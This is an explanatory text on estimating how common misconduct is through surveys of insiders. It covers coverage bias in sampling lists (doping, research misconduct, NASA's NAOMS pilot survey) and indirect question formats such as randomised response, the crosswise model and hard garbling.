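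Scientific American's *NFL players who use steroids have more injuries* notes that some of these men had played as far back as the 1940s, so the 9.1% is an average over decades in which the drugs, the sport and the rules all changed. HealthDay's *1 in 10 Ex-NFL Players Used Steroids, Poll Reports* (2009) calls the steroids "now-banned", and a player who took them before the ban broke no league rule. The list also contained only living players. If steroids shortened users' lives, the list had lost a larger share of users than of non-users by the time the questionnaire went out. On the other hand, players may have found it easier to answer honestly about steroids in a long questionnaire about old injuries than in a survey about cheating.

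### Why neither group gives a safe limit

The figures from current and former staff are not a reliable minimum and maximum. In the example with 800 and 400 people, the true 15% lies between the reported 5% and 20%, but small changes to the example are enough to put the true figure outside the reported range.

Suppose the violations began recently, so only 2% of the 400 former staff witnessed one, while the rate among current staff is still 10%. The true rate across all 1,200 people is then 7.3% (88 witnesses), so current staff who answer honestly will report 10%, which is too high. Or suppose that 25% of former staff witnessed a violation, as before, but exit agreements keep half of those witnesses from reporting it. Former staff will then report 12.5%, which is below the true 15%.

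The current-staff figure is a minimum only if leavers saw at least as many violations as those who stayed and current staff report few violations that did not happen. The former-staff figure is a maximum only if leavers saw more than those who stayed and too few of them keep silent to erase the difference. In the example, at least 60% of the former staff who witnessed violations would have to report them. A researcher may have good reasons to make these assumptions about a particular institution, for instance because resignation letters complain about skipped checks, but the survey alone does not provide those reasons. Publishing separate figures for the two groups at least lets readers apply their own assumptions, which a single pooled figure does not.

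### Complete lists and assembled lists

Anti-doping agencies can list insiders more easily than most researchers can, because they must know whom they are entitled to test. The survey of American athletes used the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency's list of 2,616 people in Olympic, Paralympic and similar sports. The agency announced the survey, and an outside research team then sent the invitations and three reminders. Of the 1,595 athletes who opened the questionnaire, the researchers analysed the answers of 1,398, or 53.4% of the list. They excluded, among others, 63 athletes who were under 18 and 31 who failed at least two attention checks, such as an instruction to answer yes.

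The questionnaire asked athletes about eight categories of substances and methods that are always banned and four that are banned only in competition, leaving out anything for which they had a medical exemption. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using at least one in the previous 12 months. The result is a range because the researchers asked about three of the substances twice, first with a yes-or-no question and later by asking how often the athlete had used them, and some answers conflicted. The higher figure includes everyone who reported use in either answer, while the lower one counts use of those three substances only if both answers reported it. For anabolic agents, 1.1% said yes to the first question but only 0.2% reported any use in the second. For asthma inhalers above the permitted dose, the figures were 1.0% and 2.6%. Some athletes may have lied inconsistently, but others probably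 misread a question, since one athlete whose answers conflicted wrote that doping should bring a lifetime ban.

Both totals include the 4.2% who had used cannabis or related drugs in competition, the most common violation. Only 2.9% reported using anything from the categories made up wholly or partly of substances and methods whose main purpose is usually doping.

The list included nearly all athletes subject to testing in spring 2020. It did not cover the major professional leagues, which have their own testing agreements. Athletes who had retired in the previous 12 months were presumably missing too, although the survey asked about conduct in those months. By the formula, if a tenth of the year's athletes had retired and had doped at twice the rate of the rest, an estimate of 9.2% would be about 0.9 percentage points too low.

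The researchers also compared the respondents with the full list. They had obtained the email addresses in three batches, grouped by the agency's assessment of doping risk in each sport, so that they wouldn't have to ask athletes to name their sport. High-risk sports accounted for 34.5% of respondents and 36.3% of the list. This comparison is useful evidence about non-response, but it can't show whether athletes who doped were less likely to reply than others in the same risk group. It provides no evidence about coverage, because it leaves out people who were never on the list.

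No comparable list exists for scientists, so researchers who survey misconduct often assemble one. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* describes a Dutch national survey. The researchers approached 22 universities and university medical centres. Eight supported the survey and gave their researchers' email addresses to the polling company that ran it. For the other 14, the addresses came from public sources such as university websites and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The company sent 63,778 emails, 9,529 eligible people began the questionnaire, and 6,813 finished it.

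An assembled list can include ineligible people and omit eligible ones. The Dutch researchers could not check in advance whether the owners of the collected addresses were eligible, so they calculated a response rate (21.2%) only for the eight supporting institutions. They also found no national statistics that matched their definition of a researcher, so they could not say whether the respondents were representative. Assembled lists can also contain duplicates. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* describes a list of 31,206 addresses taken from public email lists, on which a researcher with two workplaces could appear twice and so have two chances to be counted.

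The two sources of Dutch addresses allow a partial check. If institutions had refused to cooperate because they had more to hide, their researchers might have admitted to more violations. After adjusting for field, rank and other characteristics, the odds of frequently engaging in at least one questionable practice were 0.93 times as high at supporting institutions as at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For fabrication or falsification, the odds ratio was 1.09, but its uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.85 is too wide to rule out a sizeable difference.

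Junior researchers are likely to be missing from addresses collected this way, since many have published little and websites may be slow to list them. Among PhD candidates and junior researchers who did respond, 52.5% frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice, compared with 51.3% of all respondents. If the list had missed a fifth of the target population, all of them junior researchers with that same rate, the bias would have been only about a quarter of a percentage point. The absence of researchers who had left science is more worrying. The questions covered the previous three years, but the invitations went to people working in research at the time of the survey, so anyone who had quit in disgust or been dismissed during those years could not answer.

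### NASA's list of airline pilots

NAOMS shows what can go wrong when researchers filter a large list to find the right people. From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers asked 25,105 pilots for its airline survey about incidents they had experienced. NASA considered getting names from trade groups and unions but chose the Federal Aviation Administration's public database of licensed pilots, partly to keep the survey independent. The database contained about 640,000 pilots but did not identify the estimated 75,000 to 90,000 who flew for airlines. To avoid screening hundreds of thousands of people, NASA kept only pilots based in the United States who held an airline transport certificate, a multi-engine rating and a flight engineer certificate.

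That left 52,570 people. Even if all of them were active airline pilots, the list covered only 58% to 70% of the target population. The National Research Council attributed most of the problem to the flight engineer certificate requirement. Older jets carried a flight engineer, and pilots often began their careers in that job, but newer jets do not have one. The requirement therefore favoured older, more senior pilots, who tend to fly the largest aircraft. Wide-body aircraft made up 29.2% of the aircraft in the survey, compared with 17.0% in official traffic statistics, while small aircraft made up 6.5% instead of 18.7%. If an incident were twice as common on small aircraft as on all others, this imbalance alone would make the estimated rate about 10% too low. Weighting the answers by aircraft type could correct that part of the error, but not differences between pilots with and without the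 certificate who flew the same type.

Pilots could also have their names removed from the public database. In 2008, the only year for which the Council obtained figures, 20% of those with an airline transport certificate and 36% of those with a flight engineer certificate had done so, compared with 6% of all pilots. NASA could not find a working telephone number for 18% of the pilots on its filtered list. Of the pilots it could reach, an estimated 85% completed the survey. The Council called this response rate excellent, but it does not account for the airline pilots who were missing from the list or had no working number.

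NASA also sampled pilots, although it wanted to measure incidents per flight. A flight with four pilots has twice as many chances of entering such a sample as a flight with two. Duplicate reports inflate a count of incidents. They may not bias a rate, because the flights are duplicated too, but only if large and small crews have incidents equally often. Suppose half of all flights carry two pilots and have one incident per 1,000 flights, while the other half carry four pilots and have three. The true rate is 2 per 1,000, but a sample of pilots gives about 2.3. A multiplicity estimator would correct this by weighting each reported flight by one divided by its number of pilots. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, a chapter of the Council's assessment, concludes that the information needed for this correction does not appear to exist.

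The chapter also describes errors that a better list could not have prevented. In the survey, 161 pilots reported a total of 541 accidental landings without clearance at airports with a working control tower. Four of them accounted for 363 of these landings, and one reported 303 in a 60-day period in which he or she had flown fewer than 14 flights. Either the pilot gave a wrong answer or somebody typed it incorrectly. When incidents are rare, a few such entries can determine the estimate, and a simple check during the interview would have caught them.

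The National Research Council recommended that nobody use the public NAOMS data to calculate incident rates or trends. It did not trust even the trends, because some of the biases may have changed during the survey, particularly after the attacks of September 2001. The Council saw only an edited version of the data, so it could not say how far off the estimates were, and its main complaint was that NASA had not tried to find out. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, was milder. It concluded that NASA had designed the project appropriately, although sampling and other problems complicated the analysis. The two reviews partly agree, since the Council also approved of several of NASA's choices, including the decision to sample pilots.

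For nine months NASA ran a second survey, of private and charter flying. Its list consisted of the pilots that the airline filter had excluded. If one of them flew only for an airline, the interviewer used the airline questionnaire. Comparing those answers with the answers from the main list would have given at least a rough estimate of the rate among the missing pilots. That rate is the only quantity in the coverage bias formula that a survey normally cannot observe.

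## Question formats that hide the individual answer

A complete list of insiders is of limited use if the violators on it deny what they did, so researchers use indirect questions that remove the reason to deny it. Each answer depends partly on chance, or on a private fact such as a relative's birthday, so it does not show whether that respondent broke the rule. Because researchers know the odds, they can still estimate how common violations are in the whole group, though less precisely than from honest answers to a direct question.

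### From the answers back to the prevalence

Most of these formats use the same calculation, which Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, set out in a general form. Take one of the two possible answers, such as "yes". Let a be the chance that a violator who follows the instructions gives this answer, b the chance that anybody else does, and λ the share of all respondents who give it. If the true prevalence is π, then

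λ = aπ + b(1 − π)

The researcher sets a and b by choosing the odds, and observes λ. Solving for π gives the estimate and its standard error, where n is the number of respondents:

estimate = (λ − b)/(a − b)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / |a − b|

If everyone answers a direct question honestly, all violators say yes (a = 1) and no one else does (b = 0), so the estimate is the share who say yes. An indirect question brings a and b closer together. This protects respondents because violators and others give more similar answers, but it also magnifies the random error because the estimate involves dividing by a − b.

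### Dice, cards and forced answers

Warner proposed the original design in 1965. Applied to skipped checks, it uses two opposite statements: "I skipped at least one required check last year" and "I skipped no required check last year". The respondent secretly rolls a die, responds to the first statement on a 3, 4, 5 or 6 and to the second on a 1 or 2, and says only "correct" or "incorrect". A violator says "correct" with probability 2/3, and anyone else with probability 1/3. If 40% of respondents say "correct", the estimated share of violators is (2/5 − 1/3)/(1/3), or 20%.

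If p is the chance of getting the statement that admits the violation, the squared standard error in Warner's design is

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first term is the variance a direct question would give, and the second is the variance added by randomizing. The added variance grows without limit as p approaches 1/2, where violators and others are equally likely to answer "correct" and the researcher learns nothing. Moving p towards 1 reduces the added variance but makes answering "correct" close to a confession. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues add in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* that both statements concern the sensitive subject, so respondents may suspect a mathematical trick that exposes them.

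In forced response, chance decides whether the respondent answers the question. Van der Heijden and colleagues had people roll two dice. Those who rolled a total of 2, 3 or 4 had to say yes, those who rolled 11 or 12 had to say no, and the rest had to answer truthfully. On average, 300 people produce 50 forced yeses, 25 forced noes and 225 real answers. If 80 people say yes, about 30 of those yeses are real, so the estimate is 30/225, or 13.3%. In the formula, a is 11/12 and b is 1/6.

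People tend to overestimate how many answers are forced, so they feel safer than they are. The format's weakness is that some innocent people refuse to say yes when their roll requires it. If nobody had broken the rule but a tenth of respondents said no whatever they rolled, the estimate would be −2.2%. Van den Hout, Böckenholt and van der Heijden (2010), in *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design*, proposed asking some people directly and others by randomised response, and using both sets of answers to estimate how many people disobey the instructions.

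In 1990 Kuk proposed a card method that spares respondents from saying yes or no. In the Dutch version, the respondent draws one card from a left-hand stack that is 80% red and one from a right-hand stack that is 20% red. Respondents name the colour of the left card if their true answer is yes and of the right card if it is no. The estimated share whose true answer is yes is (λ − 0.2)/0.6, where λ is the share who say "red". This is mathematically the same as Warner's design with p = 0.8, but respondents who say "red" do not feel that they have confessed to anything.

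### The unrelated question model

In the unrelated question model, a birthday can replace the dice. Each respondent thinks of a relative's birthday without naming it. If it falls after the tenth of the month, as 67.1% of the days in a year do, the respondent answers the sensitive question. Otherwise, the respondent says whether the birthday falls between January and June, which is true of half of the remaining dates. The researcher sees a yes or a no without knowing which question it answers.

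With p as the chance of getting the sensitive question and q as the chance of a yes to the harmless one,

estimate = (λ − (1 − p)q)/p

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/p

Suppose 45.7% of 1,203 people say yes, or about 550. About 396 people got the harmless question, and half of them, 198, said yes to it. That leaves 352 yeses among the 807 people who got the sensitive question, or 43.6%. The 43.6% doping estimate for the 2011 athletics championships comes from this calculation. The standard error is √(0.457 × 0.543/1,203)/0.671, or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 43.6% plus or minus 4.2 points.

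The calculation relies on knowing the odds of getting the sensitive question, which researchers can check. Höglinger and Jann asked respondents to think of an acquaintance's house number and to answer the sensitive question if its first digit was between 1 and 5. Low first digits are more common than high ones, and under Benford's law 77.8% of people should get the sensitive question. When the researchers asked a separate group for the digit itself, 78.4% reported one between 1 and 5.

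### The crosswise model

Yu, Tian and Tang introduced the crosswise model in 2008. The respondent reads two statements, one sensitive and one harmless, and says only whether the answers to the two are the same or different. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) illustrates the model with a survey in Costa Rica that paired a statement about being willing to bribe a police officer over a traffic ticket with the statement "My mother was born in October, November, or December".

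Here p is the chance that the harmless statement is true, in this case about 0.25. A person who would pay a bribe says "same" if the mother was born in those months, and a person who would not says "same" if she was not. If λ is the share who say "same",

estimate = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/|2p − 1|

If 65% say "same", the estimate is (0.65 − 0.75)/(−0.5), or 20%. These are Warner's formulas, so the crosswise model is no more precise than his method. Its practical advantages are that respondents need no dice, nobody has to give a forced answer, and neither answer sounds like a denial.

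### Counting true statements

Two other formats ask how many statements in a list are true, without asking which. In the single sample count, everyone gets the same list, and the researcher knows the odds for each of the harmless statements. Suppose there are four harmless statements, each true for half of the respondents, and one about skipping a check. The harmless ones add 2 to the average count, so an average of 2.05 implies a prevalence of 5%:

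estimate = average count − sum of the known odds

standard error = √(s²/n)

where s² is the variance of the counts.

In a list experiment, a randomly chosen half of the respondents gets only the harmless statements, while the other half gets the same list plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages is the estimate, and the researcher does not need to know the odds to calculate it. The standard error of the estimate is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to the long and the short list. The estimate contains the random error of both averages, each of which comes from only half of the respondents.

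A count can also reveal that someone broke the rules. With four independent harmless statements, each with an even chance of being true, all four will be true for one violator in 16, who must then answer "five" to be truthful. The researcher can make this rarer by choosing harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person.

### What privacy costs in precision

If 300 people answer a direct question honestly and the true prevalence is 5%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. With the unrelated question model described above, it is 3.4 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the direct question's precision would take about seven times as many respondents, or roughly 2,200.

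The table makes the same comparison for the other formats, assuming everyone follows the instructions. The last column shows the chance that someone who gives the most incriminating answer is a violator.

| Format | Standard error with 300 respondents (points) | Respondents needed to match 300 direct answers | Chance that the most incriminating answer comes from a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.3 | 300 | 100% |
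| Forced response with two dice | 3.1 | 1,800 | 22% |
| Unrelated question, p = 0.671, q = 0.5 | 3.4 | 2,200 | 21% |
| Kuk's cards, 80% and 20% red | 4.0 | 3,100 | 17% |
| Crosswise model, p = 0.25 | 5.2 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Warner's design, p = 2/3 | 8.3 | 12,900 | 10% |
| Single sample count, four harmless statements | 5.9 | 6,600 | 100%, but rarely given |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | 11.7 | 25,900 | 100%, but rarely given |

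The ranking depends on the settings, since Warner's design with p = 0.75 would be exactly as precise as the crosswise model in the table. Among the formats that use dice, cards or birthdays, better protection always comes with a larger standard error. An answer in any of these formats still reveals something about the respondent. In the unrelated question model, a yes raises the chance that the respondent is a violator from 5% to 21%, which might matter to a suspicious employer.

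This loss of precision may be too large for institutions with only a few hundred insiders, because they don't have 2,200 people to ask. Asking everyone does not solve the problem. If all 300 employees of an institution answer a direct question honestly, there is no sampling error, but if they all answer in the unrelated-question format instead, the birthdays alone still produce a standard error of 3.2 points.

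An indirect question is therefore worth using only if it prevents enough false denials. Suppose a survey has 300 respondents, half of all violators would deny a violation if asked directly, and everyone would answer honestly under the unrelated question model. If the true prevalence is 20%, the direct question gives about 10%. That is about 10 points too low, while the indirect question has a standard error of only 3.9 points. If the true prevalence is 5%, the direct question gives 2.5%, and this shortfall is smaller than the indirect question's standard error of 3.4 points. At that prevalence, each format would come closer to the truth about half of the time, but the indirect one would sometimes miss by much more, so it has no clear advantage.

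### Questioning people with documented fraud

To test whether indirect questions make people more honest, researchers need respondents whose conduct they already know. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 70% of people found guilty of evading income tax denied ever having done so when asked directly in a face-to-face interview.

Their own experiment involved people in three Dutch cities whom the authorities had caught committing social security fraud between 1991 and 1994. All had received a sanction or a cut in income, so they were unlikely to have forgotten the fraud. In 1995, interviewers asked whether they had ever failed to declare part of their income to the social security department, as the law required. The interviewers did not know that these people had committed fraud, and the respondents did not know that the researchers would find out.

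| Method | Respondents | Share admitting fraud | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, face to face | 99 | 25% | 4.4 |
| Direct question on a computer | 47 | 19% | 5.8 |
| Forced response with two dice | 96 | 43% | 6.8 |
| Kuk's cards | 105 | 49% | 8.2 |

The dice and cards drew clearly more admissions of fraud than the face-to-face question, but about half of the respondents still did not admit to it. *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview, and Face-to-Face Direct Questioning* (2000), the journal version of the study, reports that continuing to receive benefits was one of the characteristics related to whether people admitted fraud. In the earlier text, the researchers infer that the indirect formats removed much of the embarrassment but less of the fear of repercussions. If so, these formats might help less in a workplace, where fear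 may matter more. Some respondents may also not have considered their conduct fraud, for instance if they had only reported a new job late.

The study has several weaknesses. Only 30% of the people on the original list gave a usable interview, and the invitation came from the social security department. Interviewers also moved people who could not cope with their assigned method to the direct question. This happened to 5% of those assigned cards, 9% of those assigned dice and 22% of those assigned the computer, so the groups were no longer quite random.

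Because every respondent was guilty, the study could not detect false positives, or innocent people counted as violators. It also could not easily distinguish honesty from confusion. If everyone had answered at random, the estimates would have been 44% with the dice and 50% with the cards, very close to the actual results. However, random answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. More than nine in ten respondents would have had to answer at random to raise an admission rate of 25% that far, and interviewers thought that only about a fifth had trouble understanding the procedures.

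A separate test of the cards in the general population is also encouraging. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that 30% of respondents admitted to having a personal loan when they used the cards, compared with 16% when asked directly. The credit registry's figure was 30%. Both methods gave 0% for voting for two far-right parties, which had received almost no votes. But with 291 respondents, the margin of error for the cards was almost 8 points, so the test could have missed a modest number of random answers.

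### False positives in the crosswise model

In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) looked for false positives by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost none of them could have experienced, such as receiving a donated organ or having Chagas disease, an infection found mainly in Latin America. A third of the respondents answered directly, and the others used the crosswise model.

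When asked directly, none of 548 respondents reported having a donated organ, and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. Random answering would explain this, because the formula turns an even split between "same" and "different" into a prevalence of 50%. If 16% of respondents had answered the organ question at random and 10% the Chagas question, that would have produced these estimates. Höglinger and Diekmann could not attribute the overestimates to any one cause, but they suspect several, including respondents who rushed through the instructions, harmless questions whose real odds differed from the assumed ones, and the lack of a "don't know" option.

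In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct estimate. Without the questions about organs and Chagas disease, this difference would have looked like evidence that the crosswise format worked.

Höglinger and Jann measured honesty among both violators and innocent people. They analysed answers from 6,152 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In one game, participants privately predicted the roll of an on-screen die, rolled it and reported whether they had been right. Only a sixth should have won, so the extra claimed wins showed that about 25% had cheated. In the other game, participants had to roll a six to win, and the software recorded the roll. Fewer people cheated in this game, about 5%, presumably because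 they realised that somebody could check.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using a direct question, forced response, the unrelated question model or the crosswise model. In the prediction game, 10% of the cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. The unrelated question model raised this share to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance, and forced response did not raise it. The crosswise model raised it to 28%, but also classified 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters.

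In the game with recorded rolls, about 70% of cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. The indirect formats had lower rates, although the differences were at most marginally significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that an indirect format may backfire here, because it also lets people lie without risk of discovery. The crosswise model again produced false positives, for 11.9% of the honest players. Forced response gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating, which suggests that some participants refused to say yes when the instructions told them to.

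Online workers cheating for two dollars may behave differently from employees who fear for their careers, so these results do not show that indirect questions would fail in a workplace. They also conflict with the Dutch results for forced response, possibly because the Dutch interviewers explained the procedure in person and let people practise, while the online participants had to understand it on their own.

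### Why the higher estimate is not always the truer one

Most researchers who compare question formats do not know the truth. They usually assume that people may hide a violation but will not invent one, and therefore prefer the format with the higher estimate. This is the "more is better" assumption. It works only if there are no false positives, as one can see by writing the expected estimate as

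expected estimate = πT + (1 − π)F

where T is the share of violators whom the format counts as violators, and F is the share of everybody else whom it counts as violators. A higher estimate can result from a higher T, which is an improvement, or from a higher F, which is an additional error.

In the prediction game, the crosswise estimate was about 15%, by far the closest to the true 25%. By the formula, 7 points of that estimate came from people who had cheated (25% × 28%) and 8 points from people who had not (75% × 10.7%), so more than half of the estimated cheating came from honest players. A format's total can be exactly right if the number of innocent people wrongly counted equals the number of violators missed. Höglinger and Diekmann found that these two errors almost cancelled out when they asked members of the German panel about a school qualification they already had on record.

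False positives distort an estimate most when violations are rare, as do careless mistakes on a direct question. Suppose 5% of staff skipped a check. If half of them deny it when asked directly, the estimate is 2.5%. If 20% of staff answer a crosswise question at random and the rest answer honestly, the estimate is 14%. A researcher who assumes that "more is better" would prefer the 14%, although it is 9 points from the truth and the direct estimate is only 2.5 points away.

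Random answers can raise crosswise estimates, which weakens much of the evidence for the crosswise model. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications and found an average difference of 4.88 percentage points. If the true prevalence is 5%, random answers from 11% of respondents would produce a difference of that size without any additional honest admissions. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys are inattentive.

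Even so, random answering may not fully explain the higher estimates from crosswise surveys. It pulls estimates towards 50%, which raises them for rare conduct but lowers them for conduct that most people engage in. If most people engage in some discreditable conduct and a crosswise survey still finds more of it than a direct question does, random answering cannot be the reason. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) describes a study designed to separate the effect of random answering from that of greater honesty. According to *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024), that study varied both how common an attribute was and whether people would want to claim or deny it, and found that random answering had only a minor effect. The crosswise model may therefore make some people more honest, but a higher estimate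 alone is not evidence that it has.

### Correcting for random answers with an anchor question

Atsusaka and Stevenson use the survey itself to estimate the share of random answers, then correct for them. They add an anchor question in the same crosswise format, with a sensitive statement whose prevalence is known, preferably zero. For the bribery survey, they suggest a statement about having bribed somebody to get a transplant organ sooner.

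Let γ be the share of attentive respondents, and suppose that the others choose "same" half of the time. If nobody has done what the anchor statement describes, the share who say "same" to it, λ′, depends only on γ and on p′, the chance that its harmless statement is true:

λ′ = γ(1 − p′) + (1 − γ)/2

Solving this gives γ = (λ′ − 1/2)/(1/2 − p′). The uncorrected crosswise estimate mixes the true prevalence among attentive respondents with 50% among the others, so the correction simplifies to

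corrected estimate = (uncorrected estimate − (1 − γ)/2)/γ

In the example with a true prevalence of 5% and 20% random answers, if p and p′ are both 0.25, 68% of respondents would say "same" to the question about skipped checks and 70% would say "same" to the anchor question. The uncorrected estimate would be 14%. The anchor result gives γ = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is (14% − 10%)/0.8 = 5%, which matches the true prevalence.

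The method depends on three assumptions. Inattentive people must choose each answer equally often, which researchers can ensure by randomising the order of the answers. Asking one question must not change how people answer the other. Respondents must also be equally attentive to both questions, which is harder to guarantee. If Höglinger and Diekmann had used their organ question as an anchor for the question about Chagas disease, the corrected estimate would have been about −4% instead of zero, although sampling error could explain the difference.

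A more basic problem is that random answers contain no information about the people who gave them. Atsusaka and Stevenson report that their estimate stayed accurate in simulations where 5% of attentive respondents and up to 45% of inattentive ones had the sensitive attribute. But their correction can only recover the rate among attentive respondents. If 20% of staff answered at random, and 45% of that group were violators compared with 5% of the rest, the true prevalence would be 13% but the corrected estimate would still be 5%. This could easily happen in a survey of violations, because people with something to hide may answer at random on purpose.

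The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because the researcher must estimate γ too. With 300 respondents, the standard error in the example rises from 5.4 to about 8.8 points, which makes an estimate of 5% practically useless. For older surveys without an anchor question, Atsusaka and Stevenson calculate what the result would have been with different shares of random answers. They apply this method to 49 published estimates and conclude that many would differ significantly from the direct estimates only if fewer than 20% of respondents had been inattentive.

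### The extended crosswise model

In the extended crosswise model, which Heck, Hoffmann and Moshagen introduced in 2018, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The harmless statement has complementary probabilities of being true in the two groups, for example 20% and 80%. If everyone follows the instructions, the share who say "different" in one group should equal the share who say "same" in the other. With a true prevalence of 5%, 23% of the first group would say "different" and 23% of the second would say "same".

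The sum changes if some people always choose the same answer. If a tenth of respondents say "different" regardless of the truth, the shares become 30.7% and 79.3%, which add up to 110%. The excess over 100% is the share of such respondents, so the researcher can correct for them. Sayed and colleagues call this "one-saying", because in some surveys the answer read "I have One 'yes' and One 'no' answer". If 20% of respondents answer at random instead, the shares are 28.4% and 71.6%. These add up to exactly 100%, so the test doesn't detect the random answers, even though they raise the estimate from 5% to 14%.

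To estimate how many people answer at random, Sayed and colleagues add a control question to which they know the correct response. In their surveys, a respondent memorises one of five numbers, and the harmless statement is that this number appears in a second set of five. For the control question, the second set contains either all or none of the original numbers, and the other statement should be true of everyone, so the researchers know whether each respondent should say "same" or "different". Half of the people who answer at random will be right by luck, so twice the error rate estimates the share who answered at random. The control question is more precise than an anchor question because it involves neither real chance nor a sensitive subject. But people who answer a dull question carefully may still choose at random when asked about a violation.

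Respondents may get a control question wrong even when they are not answering at random. Sayed and colleagues used the statement "I am a licensed/accredited athlete" in four surveys of elite athletes, and between 12.7% and 19.7% gave the wrong response. Some apparently did not know they held a licence because their sports association had arranged it. The researchers needed a more complicated calculation to separate this ignorance from random answering, and they now recommend a question with an obvious answer, such as whether a picture shows an aeroplane.

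Sayed and colleagues also gave less weight to people who finished the survey very quickly. The fastest respondent received a tenth of full weight, and someone with the median time received nine tenths. With all the corrections, the doping estimates from the four surveys fell by between a quarter and two thirds. The size of the reduction depends partly on judgements about how quickly an honest person can answer, although Sayed and colleagues report that other reasonable weights made little difference. Hard garbling, in which the survey software alters some answers at random, avoids much of this problem because respondents do not have to do the randomising themselves.

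## Protecting employees who fear retaliation

Athletes surveyed at a championship answer researchers who have no power over them and go home a few days later, whereas employees go back to work the next morning. Their employer may have commissioned the survey and may see the results by team and act on them, so a "yes" can do harm even if nobody knows who gave it. For example, if a testing laboratory learns that three of the eight people in one team reported skipped checks, it may audit the whole team, including people who did nothing wrong. The team's manager, knowing that somebody talked, may also punish whoever he suspects.

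Employees have good reason to fear retaliation. A summary on VoxDev, a development economics website, cites research by Adams-Prassl and colleagues on people who reported violence by a co-worker. Their employment and earnings fell sharply and stayed lower for at least five years.

An employer can expose informants by acting on what they report. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) analyse a game between an employer, a manager who may misbehave and an employee who can report it. If the employer investigates only after a complaint, the manager can infer from an investigation that the employee complained, so he can silence the employee by threatening to retaliate if there is one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the employer must make its actions depend less on complaints, for instance by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained.

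### Why employees can defeat randomised response

Randomised response is supposed to hide the informant in a similar way, but it depends on people who saw nothing being willing to say yes when a die roll requires it. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that employees who think strategically will not do so, because they still choose their own answers and the die does not change the consequences of a yes. In theory, randomised response is therefore equivalent to a direct question.

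Suppose 300 employees, 30 of whom witnessed a violation, are asked whether they witnessed one. Each privately rolls a die, says yes on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and otherwise answers truthfully. If everyone follows the instructions, all 30 witnesses say yes, and so do 90 of the other 270 because of their rolls. A person who said yes then has a 25% chance of being a witness. But the 90 gain nothing by saying yes and may attract suspicion. If half of them say no instead, the chance rises to 40%, and if all of them do, everyone who says yes is a witness. Witnesses who would have been afraid to answer a direct question will then say no too. If nobody says yes, the usual formula estimates that −50% of employees witnessed a violation.

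*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence from nine experiments that the noise these techniques add can make respondents worry that others will interpret an innocent answer as an admission. Several of the randomized response estimates were lower than those from direct questions.

Respondents also control their answers in the other indirect formats. With a list of statements, for example, a manager could tell the whole team to give the smallest believable number.

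### Letting the software change the answers

In hard garbling, the respondent simply answers yes or no, and the survey software turns a known share of the noes into yeses before storing them. It never changes a yes. If g is the share of noes that it changes and λ is the share of yeses in the stored data, then

estimate = (λ − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose that g is 20% and that all 30 witnesses among the 300 employees say yes. The software changes 54 of the 270 noes, so the file contains 84 yeses, or 28%. The estimate is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%, which is correct.

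If s is the share of respondents who said yes, the chance that a stored yes is genuine is s/(s + g(1 − s)), here 30/84 or 36%. This protection does not depend on anyone's cooperation. If 299 employees say no and one says yes, the file will contain about 60 other yeses. Garbling also makes denial less attractive, because a witness who says no has a one-in-five chance of appearing in the file as a yes.

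The estimate is more precise if the software marks exactly 60 of the 300 forms in advance and stores a yes for those forms whatever the answer, rather than deciding separately for each respondent. The researcher then subtracts 60 from the number of yeses and divides by 240, so garbling in effect discards a fifth of the answers. With 300 respondents and a true prevalence of 5%, as in the earlier comparison of question formats, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for separate random decisions and 1.3 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

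However, fixing the number of forms that the software marks as yes in each team weakens the protection. A manager who knows that the software marked two forms in a team of ten, and who sees three yeses, can work out that at least one person really said yes.

Hard garbling requires respondents to trust the people running the survey, because they can't see what the software does the way they can see a die roll. The formula also recovers only the share of people who chose to say yes, so the estimate still leaves out witnesses who stay silent despite the protection.

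### Behaviour in the laboratory

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory on students in Lausanne in 2015. *Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) describes 36 sessions with 720 participants, who earned about 37 Swiss francs each. Hard garbling produced more informative reports than direct questions, as the theory predicted, but randomised response worked much better than predicted. Some participants made false accusations, which caused a small but persistent bias in the estimated effects of the survey designs.

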